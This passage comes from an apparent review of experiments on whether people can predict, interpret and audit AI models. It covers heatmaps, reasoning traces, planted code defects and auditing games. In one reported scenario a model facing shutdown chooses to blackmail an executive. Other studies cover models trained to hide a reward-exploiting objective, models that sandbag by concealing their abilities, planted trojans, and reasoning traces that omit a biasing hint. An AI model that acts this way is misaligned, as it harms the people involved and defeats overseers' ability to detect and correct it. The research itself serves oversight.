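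The drop in accuracy on the model's errors is a problem for anyone hoping to use explanations to catch mistakes. In a different task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. Depending on the method, they accepted 54% to 67% of the wrong predictions about birds. They also overestimated their own understanding, rating it 3.8 on average after the task, close to "good", and 3.5 once they had seen their scores.

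### How correct an explanation has to be

Colin and colleagues found no sign that more faithful explanations were better at helping people predict a model, though one would expect them to be. They measured faithfulness by deleting the pixels each heatmap marked as most important and recording how far the model's score fell. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. But the methods also differed in how complex and cluttered their heatmaps looked, so these or other differences may have hidden a benefit from faithfulness.

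Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied only the correctness of the explanations. They generated wavy curves of 200 points and hid a bump 30 points long at a random position in each. An upward bump made the curve Class A and a downward one made it Class B. The rest of the curve rose and fell by similar amounts, so the bump did not stand out. The 200 participants believed they were predicting an AI's decisions, but there was no AI, and the "decision" was always the true class. The researchers therefore knew the correct explanation for every decision, which is rarely possible with real models.

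Participants saw each curve with a heatmap over part of it. A fully correct heatmap covered the bump. For less correct versions, the researchers slid the highlighted region sideways until it overlapped the bump by 85%, 70% or 55%. Each person saw only one version and made 20 predictions with feedback, then 20 test predictions without it. The heatmap stayed visible during the test, but it could not reveal the answer because it showed only where the bump was, not which way it pointed. The two classes were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

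| Overlap with the bump | Mean accuracy | Corrected for chance | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 0.38 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 0.25 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 0.09 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 0.05 | 2 of 48 |

Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues chose 10 percentage points, or two extra errors in 20 predictions, as the smallest difference they would treat as important. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, and lower at 70% than at 85%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated drop was 6.6 points, but the data were compatible with anything from a 14.8-point drop to a 1.7-point rise. They found no drop from 70% to 55% and could rule out one of 10 points or more.

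Baer and colleagues take this pattern to suggest a threshold, somewhere between 70% and 100% overlap, below which further errors no longer matter. A simpler explanation for the flat part is that people at 70% overlap were already within 4.4 points of guessing, so a 10-point drop would have put them below chance. The experiment shows that a heatmap displaced by 30% was nearly useless for this task. But it had no group without heatmaps, so it is unclear whether displaced heatmaps led people away from the bump or just failed to lead them to it.

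Participants' scores were split, which the averages do not show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. Someone guessing has about a 0.6% chance of doing that well, so luck cannot explain the high scores. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the model, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

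Baer and colleagues also asked participants what pattern they thought the AI used. Two coders classified the 200 answers and settled their 27 disagreements by discussion. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described peaks and troughs, 9 described something else, such as a trend, and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have known more than they could put into words, since the curves were abstract and the answers short. Others may have learned to associate certain shapes under the highlight with each class, which is enough to predict well without knowing the rule. Conversely, at 85% overlap, 9 of the 17 people who named the right rule still scored below 80%.

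Participants' ratings of the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI worked, correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately (0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. Even at 55% overlap, where people did little better than guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full overlap. Within the fully correct group, the ratings gave some information about the people who predicted well and almost none about those who did not. Developers who rely on such ratings would therefore have the least warning when the explanations are misleading.

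### Predicting a model and catching its errors

A person can predict a model's output correctly without noticing that the output is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested these two abilities separately in experiments on apartment prices. The models were simple formulas that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Each participant was given a model with either two or eight features, and half of each group could see the numbers in the formula. In the first experiment, participants guessed the model's price for each apartment, saw the model's actual price, and then estimated the true price. Because prices are continuous, the researchers scored the guesses by their distance from the model's price instead of marking them right or wrong.

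Seeing the formula helped people predict the model only when the formula had two features rather than eight. People who saw the eight-feature formula predicted the model worse than every other group, including those who saw no formula. Better prediction did not lead people to use the model better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people given an eight-feature model with its formula hidden, although everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's price estimate.

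The last apartment in the sequence had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price for this apartment was far too high. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than those who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high, more like those in most of the United States.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for why people who saw the model's formula were worse at correcting its mistakes. They may have anchored on the high price they had just predicted the model would give, or the extra numbers on the screen may have distracted them from the apartment's strange floor plan. In a third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes. In a fourth,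 participants did not predict the model's output, and the disadvantage returned, except among people who also saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual. Anchoring on one's own prediction cannot explain the fourth experiment, so distraction is the better explanation.

Participants needed only the formula to predict the model. To catch its error, they also had to know that nobody pays $1,050,000 extra for three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment, and to think of that while looking at the formula.

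### Simulation tests for language models

Forward simulation is awkward with language models because their outputs are long and varied, and people can often answer the question themselves. Researchers therefore tend to ask participants how a specific change to the prompt would affect the answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) did this with yes/no questions that require some reasoning. Participants might see a model's answer to whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predict its answer for a sports car. The instructions told them to predict the model's answer rather than give their own. Participants predicted more accurately when they saw the model's explanation of its original answer.

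Hong and Roth ran the same test with two language models as predictors. The explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger one could already predict more without help. The gain also depended on how the researchers had edited the questions. A gain therefore reflects the predictor and the test questions as well as the explanation. Part of it may also come from the predictors answering more often, since they could apparently decline to guess. Hase and Bansal avoided that problem by requiring a prediction for every input.

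Tests with language models as predictors are much cheaper than tests with people, but they can measure something other than how well the predictor understands the model. Poché and colleagues found that adding explanations changed their language models' predictions only slightly, and the predictors seemed mostly to be solving the original task themselves. Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this, but an explanation can then help simply by revealing which real class each label stands for. An explanation that did only this beat every genuine explanation method in the comparison, although it contained nothing about how the model worked.

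Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a much larger test from mistakes and oddities that models produced in response to mostly real user prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum, whose two parameters were named "max" and "min". Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses with the original code, and in 1 of 30 after an automated investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else. The misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors.

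The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was no more than 15, and discarded the cases in between. The false claims were plausible, because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying. A predictor saw the original conversation and the claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The score was the chance that a random true claim would get a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

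All the predictors were language models, not people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues also gave it one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features, including the natural language autoencoder, and it scored between 0.808 and 0.812. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not benefit either, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the autoencoder. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims.

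It is unclear whether the tools would help people. A person who could infer less from the conversation would have more to gain, as Hong and Roth's weaker predictor did, but would also have to read many descriptions of internal activity, most of them irrelevant. The test excluded behaviours without a clear, reproducible cause, and it provides little evidence about how well tools find odd behaviours in the first place. Similar tools have helped in auditing games, where researchers hide a behaviour in a model and others look for it.

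### From behaviour to mechanism

When a test hides the model's outputs, balances the cases and includes a group without explanations, a high score is good evidence that people can predict the model's outputs on inputs like those in the test. A loan officer who can predict the model's refusals, for example, can tell an applicant what to expect and will notice if the model behaves differently after an update.

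Correct predictions show that people can anticipate a model's outputs, but they are much weaker evidence that people know how the model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues built their two-feature and eight-feature models to give the same rounded price for every ordinary apartment in the test, so someone could have predicted all those prices without being able to tell which model had produced them. Similarly, some people in Baer and colleagues' study scored high but named the wrong pattern.

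Karvonen and colleagues found something similar when they trained language models to predict the effects of edits. They trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the results of experiments on Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same held with the roles reversed. Llama had no access to Qwen's internals, so it must have learned regularities in Qwen's behaviour.

Counterfactual tests, which ask people to predict a model's output after its input is edited, can help distinguish people who understand the model from those who predict it correctly for the wrong reasons. For example, a loan officer who believes that a bank's model relies on income, when it actually uses postcode, would wrongly predict its decision on a well-paid applicant from a poor postcode. But the test covers only the edits its designers included, and several models with different workings may still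 agree on all of them.

Unusual inputs are harder still. Baer and colleagues took their test curves from the same program as their training curves, and Colin and colleagues tested people on photographs similar to those used for training. An officer could predict the bank's model correctly for a year and then be completely wrong about the first applicant whose income appears on the form in another currency. To learn how people handle such cases, researchers have to include some in the test and score them separately, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with the three-bathroom apartment.

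## Tests of how people read a model's written reasoning

In prediction tests, people have to infer a model's reasons from its behaviour. A reasoning trace seems to make this unnecessary, because it states reasons in plain English. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that writes a page about each applicant before recommending approval or refusal. The loan officer can read that page as they would a colleague's memo and judge whether the reasoning is sound.

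*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to read a model's written reasoning, or trace, as an account of how the model reached its answer. People naturally read it that way because it comes before the answer, is full of words like "therefore", and usually makes the answer more accurate. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the text so far is the only thing it carries forward. The paper compares the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each wipe. That person would write whatever helped them continue, perhaps private abbreviations or results without the working, and an outsider could easily misread the board. Developers often reward only a model's final answer in training, so nothing forces the trace to mean what an English reader thinks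 it means.

### Soundness and role

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates two things a person may be checking when they read a trace. Validity is whether the trace's facts are right and its steps follow. Faithfulness is whether the trace shows what the model did, meaning which parts of the text, if any, led to the answer.

The officer might read that repayments would take 45% of an applicant's income, that the bank's limit is 40%, and that the application should therefore fail. The officer can confirm that this reasoning is sound with a calculator and the bank's rulebook. But the model may have been responding to the applicant's postcode, and might have recommended refusal even if repayments were 30% of income. Conversely, a trace with an arithmetic mistake is unsound, but that mistake may be what produced the wrong recommendation.

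*State over Tokens* illustrates the gap with a program that generates the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 by computing each number from the earlier ones. The program needs the earlier numbers, but they don't reveal the formula. A second program could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten from every number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still compute the sequence correctly, but a reader who took the written numbers literally would get every value wrong.

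A reader who knows the subject can tell whether a trace is sound by reading it, but researchers have to intervene on the model to find out what role a sentence in the trace played.

### The sentence-deletion test

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, used such an intervention to get ground truth for a reading test. They had DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Qwen3-32B solve 15 school-level arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. Both models got every problem right. The researchers split the 30 reasoning traces into sentences and picked target sentences. For each target, they deleted a single earlier sentence and had the model write the target again. If the new sentence meant something different, the target depended on the deleted one.

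Let q be the problem, s₁, s₂ and so on the sentences of the trace, and M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) the sentence the model writes next. The target sentence sₜ depends on an earlier sentence sₖ if and only if M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) differs in meaning from M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without sₖ). Here k must be less than t − 1, which excludes the sentence just before the target, because the model would write that sentence again if it were deleted. The test therefore can't detect dependence on the preceding sentence, which the target may build on most directly.

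The models always produced their most probable next token, so random variation could not change the target. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. Levy and colleagues counted scores of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and dropped the cases in between. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

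They then wrote 50 questions, each with a target sentence and four earlier sentences. Exactly one of the four would change the target if deleted, and participants had to pick it. As a hint, they saw how the model's replacement sentence began. All 80 participants had a degree and spoke English as their first language, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

One problem asks how many metres James runs in total if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Option A is a remark that James is doing sprints, option B is a restatement of the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres, option C is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and option D is a proposal to look at the components. The correct answer is C, because without that sentence the model began "So first, maybe I should find" instead of producing the target. Option B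 looks like the obvious choice because it contains the fact that the target repeats.

Deleting B probably made no difference because the problem still included the figure of 60 metres. The model could have used B when it wrote the original trace, then taken the figure from the problem when B was gone. A person who chose B may therefore have correctly identified where the figure came from and only mispredicted the effect of deleting B.

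### What the low scores mean

Participants answered 29.0% of questions correctly on average, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Neither a science background nor familiarity with reasoning traces made a detectable difference, and people who spent longer on a question were no more likely to get it right.

The average combines two different results. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Guessing alone would be unlikely to produce an average that low, so many participants must have shared a way of reading that led them to the wrong options. But this doesn't establish that Qwen's traces are harder to read in general, because each model supplied only about half of the 50 questions, and the statistical tests allowed for differences between participants but not between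 questions.

Participants often agreed with one another, but their agreement did not guarantee a correct answer. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same option, and that option was correct on 10 (40%). (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 61%, so it is unclear whether the majority did better than chance.

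Most people were right about one question, in which a model works out how many of 16 dance students take jazz. The target sentence divides 16 by 4 and depends on an earlier sentence that proposes to calculate 25% of 16. Without the earlier sentence, the model began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25", apparently the same calculation in decimals. In another question, the model has just worked out that 16 glasses cost $64, and the target sentence is "Wait, is that right?" Most people thought this depended on the sentence that calculates the discounted price, but it depended on "Okay, let's see", the first sentence of the trace. Without that first sentence, the model went straight on to state the total.

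These dependencies between sentences are real, and it is useful to know that readers cannot see them. But when the next sentence changes, the model may just be doing the same calculation in a different way or pausing to check one fewer time. If it was almost equally likely to pause or continue, a tiny disturbance could decide which it did. Levy and colleagues argue that people who misidentify these dependencies cannot use the trace as a faithful explanation. That is true for someone who wants to know why the model wrote each sentence. But the loan officer mostly wants to know why the model refused the applicant, and the test did not measure that.

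Levy and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models use language under very different rules from people. Supporting that conclusion would require a comparison with human writing, which the study lacks. People might be just as bad at telling which sentence in a colleague's notes affected a later one, in the sense that removing the first would have changed the second. The comparison would be hard to make, because a colleague cannot rewrite the page with one sentence missing and no memory of the first attempt.

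The study also doesn't estimate the best possible score. If nothing in the text shows that "Okay, let's see" will affect a sentence much later, even a perfect reader would score badly.

### Other ways to find the steps that mattered

Several teams have measured how a reasoning step affects the model's answer rather than its next sentence. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) alters a step slightly, keeps the wording natural, and makes the model answer immediately. If the answer stays the same, the paper classes the step as decorative. Altering a step avoids the gap in the reasoning that deleting it would leave, but the change may have no effect if other steps carry the same information.

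Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, found a lot of such redundancy. Deleting or replacing a single step rarely affected whether a model reached the right answer, because it could recover what it needed from the rest. They therefore removed steps in groups to find a small core that still led to the answer. They used only problems that the model usually got wrong without written reasoning, so the reasoning as a whole was necessary. Even so, their best method cut the reasoning to between 18% and 31% of the steps needed to reach the answer.

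Redundancy is likely to be worse on easy problems. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had a model finish its solution 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it. They measured the step's importance as the change in how often the model reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, two sentences both raised the possibility of a mistake. The first had no effect, while the second, which led the model to an error in the position of a point, raised the proportion of runs reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%. Solutions to competition problems almost always contained at least one step with a clear effect, but solutions to GSM8K problems, the kind Levy and colleagues used, contained one less often.

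A step can be logically necessary even when its measured importance is zero. If a model is certain to work out part of a calculation correctly, writing that part down doesn't change its chance of success, even though the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition. Their measure identifies the points where a solution could have either succeeded or failed. An officer who wants to know which facts the recommendation depends on needs a different method.

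Both studies used language models as readers instead of people. Nikankin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to distinguish important reasoning steps from removable ones, and it was right at most 60% of the time, when chance was 50%. Classifiers trained on the reasoning model's internal activity were right about 80% of the time or more. The comparison may favour the classifiers because the labels also came from signals inside that model, although the team ran a control with other labels.

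Du and colleagues trained language models to recognize the steps that mattered, which were about 2% of all steps. When a solution ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the steps that the better-trained models ranked in the top 0.5% did matter. When it ended in a right answer, only 8% to 16% did, although measurement noise would have allowed a score of about 72%. The text therefore contains some information about which steps matter, but it is hard to extract even with training. This makes it less likely that Levy and colleagues' participants failed because they misread the text in some way peculiar to humans.

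In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) point out that deletion can also fail because the model may write the missing idea again a few sentences later. They regenerated traces repeatedly until an idea stayed out, then compared the final decisions with those in traces that contained it. They applied this method to a fictional scenario in which a model about to be shut down can blackmail an executive. Some traces contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the motive. In all four models tested, removing such sentences barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The experiment tested only what the sentences contributed, so Macar and colleagues don't rule out that something like self-preservation operated inside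 the models.

### Finding errors in a trace

People who cannot identify which sentence influenced another may still be able to recognize bad reasoning. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested this in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, factual question answering and logic, using six prompts that each organized the solution differently. They kept 27 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format. For nine of these, they made versions of the solutions with one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

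The 50 participants, recruited from university courses, each checked one problem in all six formats. Only some versions contained an error. Participants could select the faulty step, say there was no error, or say they couldn't tell. At the end, they chose the format they had found most helpful for evaluating AI outputs.

| Format | Flagged a faulty solution | Flagged a correct solution | Located the error | Preferred by |
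|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer requested without reasoning | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 | 3 |
| Step by step | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 | 11 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 | 13 |
| Series of subproblems | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 | 11 |
| General template, then solution | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 7 |

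Participants flagged 92% to 96% of the faulty solutions in every format. That is probably better than they would do in ordinary use, because they knew to look for errors and could compare a faulty version with correct versions of the same problem. The count also includes people who said they couldn't tell. The solutions averaged about four steps, whereas the reasoning models in Du and colleagues' study often wrote hundreds.

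Lim and colleagues emphasize that the subproblem format had 2.7 times the false-alarm rate of the step-by-step format (20.8% against 7.7%). But those rates come from only five false alarms and two, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the formats were equally good. The evidence on locating errors is stronger. People found the faulty step 95% of the time in the step-by-step format and 57% of the time in the format with a plan. Each format had its own text, so part of this difference could come from where the errors were rather than from the format itself.

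The gap between what people preferred and what helped them is less clear than the paper suggests. The format with a plan was the most popular, but only by 13 votes to 11, and five people saw no difference. When asked which format made it easiest to find where the reasoning went wrong, participants most often chose subproblems, followed by step by step. They had in fact located the most errors in those two formats, so their answers to this specific question about their experience were more informative than their overall preference.

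In another part of the study, Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to the final answer. Participants' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.11 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had no ground truth for this question, so they couldn't tell whose answers were right.

The error-detection results measure only how well participants could judge whether an argument was sound. The researchers inserted the errors after GPT-5 had answered correctly, so the errors played no part in how it reached its answers. Finding them therefore taught participants nothing about how GPT-5 solves problems.

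### Biased reasoning without an obvious error

Soundness is enough for many purposes. If every fact and step in the trace about a loan applicant is correct, and together they justify the refusal, the officer can defend the decision regardless of what happened inside the model. Soundness is less helpful when the evidence is mixed and the trace includes only some of it.

Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They collected 40 reasoning traces in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave it the same questions without the hint, followed by progressively longer openings of those traces, and had it continue 100 times from each opening. The more of the trace it received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The increase was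 usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

A careful reader might still find a weak step in such a trace, since the answer was wrong. But part of the bias lay in what the model left out. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second look, appeared 30% less often across the traces when the model had seen a hint. Someone reading a single trace can't notice this, because they don't know how often the model would otherwise have reconsidered.

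## Searches for planted faults

When a reader finds nothing wrong with a reasoning trace, the reader may have missed a problem, or there may have been none. Researchers can tell these cases apart by planting a fault in a model, a piece of code or a set of rules, and giving it to people who do not know what the fault is or whether there is one. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can check every verdict against it.

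### Hits and false alarms

The hit rate is the share of faulty items that people flag as faulty, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items they flag. Suppose the bank gives its loan officers 100 of the model's recommendations, 10 of which it has altered to break its own rules.

| Officer | Faulty items flagged (of 10) | Sound items flagged (of 90) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct overall |
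|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Checks each item | 7 | 18 | 70% | 20% | 79% |
| Flags everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The officer who approves everything has the highest overall accuracy but has caught none of the faulty recommendations. As in prediction tests, overall accuracy depends on the mix of cases. If half the recommendations had been faulty, this officer would have scored 50% and the one who checks would have scored 75%.

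The hit rate alone is misleading too, because an officer can get 100% by flagging everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, warns that scoring only hits rewards suspicion and recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors.

It also gives the standard formulas for separating a person's ability to tell faulty items from sound ones (sensitivity, d′) from their general readiness to flag things (the criterion, c). If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

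d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F) and c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)],

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the officer who checks each item, Φ⁻¹(0.70) is 0.52 and Φ⁻¹(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.37 and c is about 0.16. A positive c means a lean towards approval. Someone who flags items at random has a d′ of zero, however many they flag.

The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because Φ⁻¹ is then infinite. The usual fix is to add a half to the number of flagged items and one to the total. This is crude when there are few faulty items. It would give the officer who approves everything a d′ of about 0.85, because adding a half changes a rate based on 10 items much more than one based on 90. With equal numbers of faulty and sound items, it would give that officer the correct d′ of zero.

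A hit rate can be low because the searchers were not shown the evidence they needed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats human monitoring as a detection task, distinguishes between an overseer's access to the signs of a problem and their ability to notice them. For example, a loan officer cannot catch a misread payslip if the screen does not show the payslip.

### The pull towards approval

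Engineers sometimes control robots with formal specifications, which are rules written in logical notation, and often describe these rules as interpretable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. None had tested the claim on people other than their own authors.

Siu and colleagues tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which blue robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting the stationary red robots. A specification limited the plans the blue robots could make, and participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, invalid because no plan could obey it, or invalid because some plans that obeyed it would lose. Each person judged 30 cases and earned 67 cents for each correct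 answer.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would give 33%. But half the specifications were valid, so a person who called all of them valid would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the average participant. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 9 points over 30 cases, so the participants differed a lot in ability.

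People judged valid specifications correctly more often than incorrectly, but the reverse was true of specifications that allowed blue to lose. Both differences were large. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, which would lead them to approve every valid specification and many faulty ones. If so, the problem lies partly in how people search, and training them to look for a losing plan might help.

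The scoring may also overstate how often people would let a bad specification through. Participants got no credit if they thought no plan could obey a specification when some plans could obey it and lose. An operator who made the same mistake would still have rejected the specification.

Translating the notation into English did not detectably improve accuracy, although participants preferred it. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. As one remedy, Siu and colleagues propose showing people several specifications and asking which is valid, so that they cannot simply approve the one in front of them. The researchers do not apply their figures directly to real robots, whose operators would have more at stake and some idea of how often specifications are valid.

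People can miss faults in more familiar material too. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six small programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a blatant defect in two others, which made an automatic check fail and display a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which the check did not catch. Participants were told that passing the check did not guarantee correct code. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

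Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). They readily noticed the blatant defects, but this is weak evidence of vigilance, because they could not hand in the code until it passed the check.

The 39% also depends on the choice of defects, and a different six might have given a very different average. In a billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 participants fixed it. In a timetable task, the code merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped, and only 1 of 12 fixed it.

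Few of the misses came from people who did no checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required check, but often they only reran an existing example or asked the agent to look over its own work. In 35 tasks, they checked something relevant to the requirements and produced evidence of the defect, such as a wrong total. In five of those, they did not realize what the evidence meant, and in four others they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. (Two of the 28 successful fixes came about in other ways.)

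Participants were usually confident in the code even when they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

People fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, participants saw the results of their first solutions, and one said afterwards that this had made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Practice may also have helped. As with the errors that Lim and colleagues planted, suspecting a trap probably led people to catch more faults than they would at work. The frequency of defects may have had the same effect, since four of the six tasks contained one, and a regular user of AI interviewed before the experiment described checking less once a system had proved reliable.

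Even an obvious failure may not keep people alert for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the 72 tasks with correct code, so it is unclear whether the people who fixed more defects were better at telling good code from bad or more suspicious of all code.

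### Auditing games

Researchers can also plant a fault in a model itself and ask people to find it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, hidden associations that make a model give a particular output when it encounters a trigger, and tested whether interpretability tools helped people discover the triggers. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which built on this benchmark, crowdworkers in earlier work identified the trojans 49% of the time in questions with eight options, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The competition's report describes such tests as a basic sanity check. They are easier than a real audit, in which nobody supplies a list of possible faults.

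In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue an objective that exploited flaws in how its training scored answers, and then trained it not to reveal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, using methods that included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of its training data. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams succeeded. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) add in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. Only the three successful teams had access to these samples.

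Because only one team worked without the data, the result cannot show how much of that team's failure came from lacking the data and how much from skill, luck or other differences. It also does not establish that the interpretability tools would have been enough on their own. This matters to outside auditors because a developer may not give them its training data. If the bank bought its model from another company, its auditors could have to work without that data, as the team that failed did.

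The three successes are unlikely to be lucky guesses, because the teams had to identify a specific and unusual objective. But all four teams examined a faulty model, so the game could not measure how often they would have reported a hidden objective in a sound one.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors examined three sound models and two that had been trained to hide some of their abilities. In the first phase, the auditors flagged all three sound models and one of the faulty ones, and they judged only the other faulty model fit for deployment. They did only slightly better in a second phase, in which they could also train the models. The designers had given two of the sound models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. One team and five models are too few to estimate the rate of hits or false alarms reliably.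 The game does show that auditors can find something suspicious in a sound model, which a game with only faulty models would not reveal.

Auditing games with human players are hard to run at scale. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the auditors need time available and cannot play again once they know the answer. Comparing a dozen tools fairly would require many new teams. They instead trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for about 11,600 investigations in all.

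This scale allowed comparisons that would be impractical with people. The agent identified the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time with only ordinary chat and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of plain text. How the researchers had trained the models mattered just as much. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Some tools that helped the agent with the easier models worsened its results on the harder ones.

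The change loses evidence about how people would use the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which revealed useful evidence often failed to help the agent. When the agent had a simpler version of the text-continuation tool, it never used the tool in two thirds of its runs. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the agent mistook it for a tendency to flatter the user. The benchmark cannot show whether human auditors would interpret such evidence better or give up before reading most of it.

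The scoring was also lenient. The agent made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right, so a success could include nine wrong guesses. All 56 models had planted faults, so the test could not measure how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model. Even counting the wrong guesses would be difficult, because Sheshadri and colleagues had not removed the original model's existing quirks, and a guess that matched no planted fault might still describe a real problem.

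### What a successful search shows

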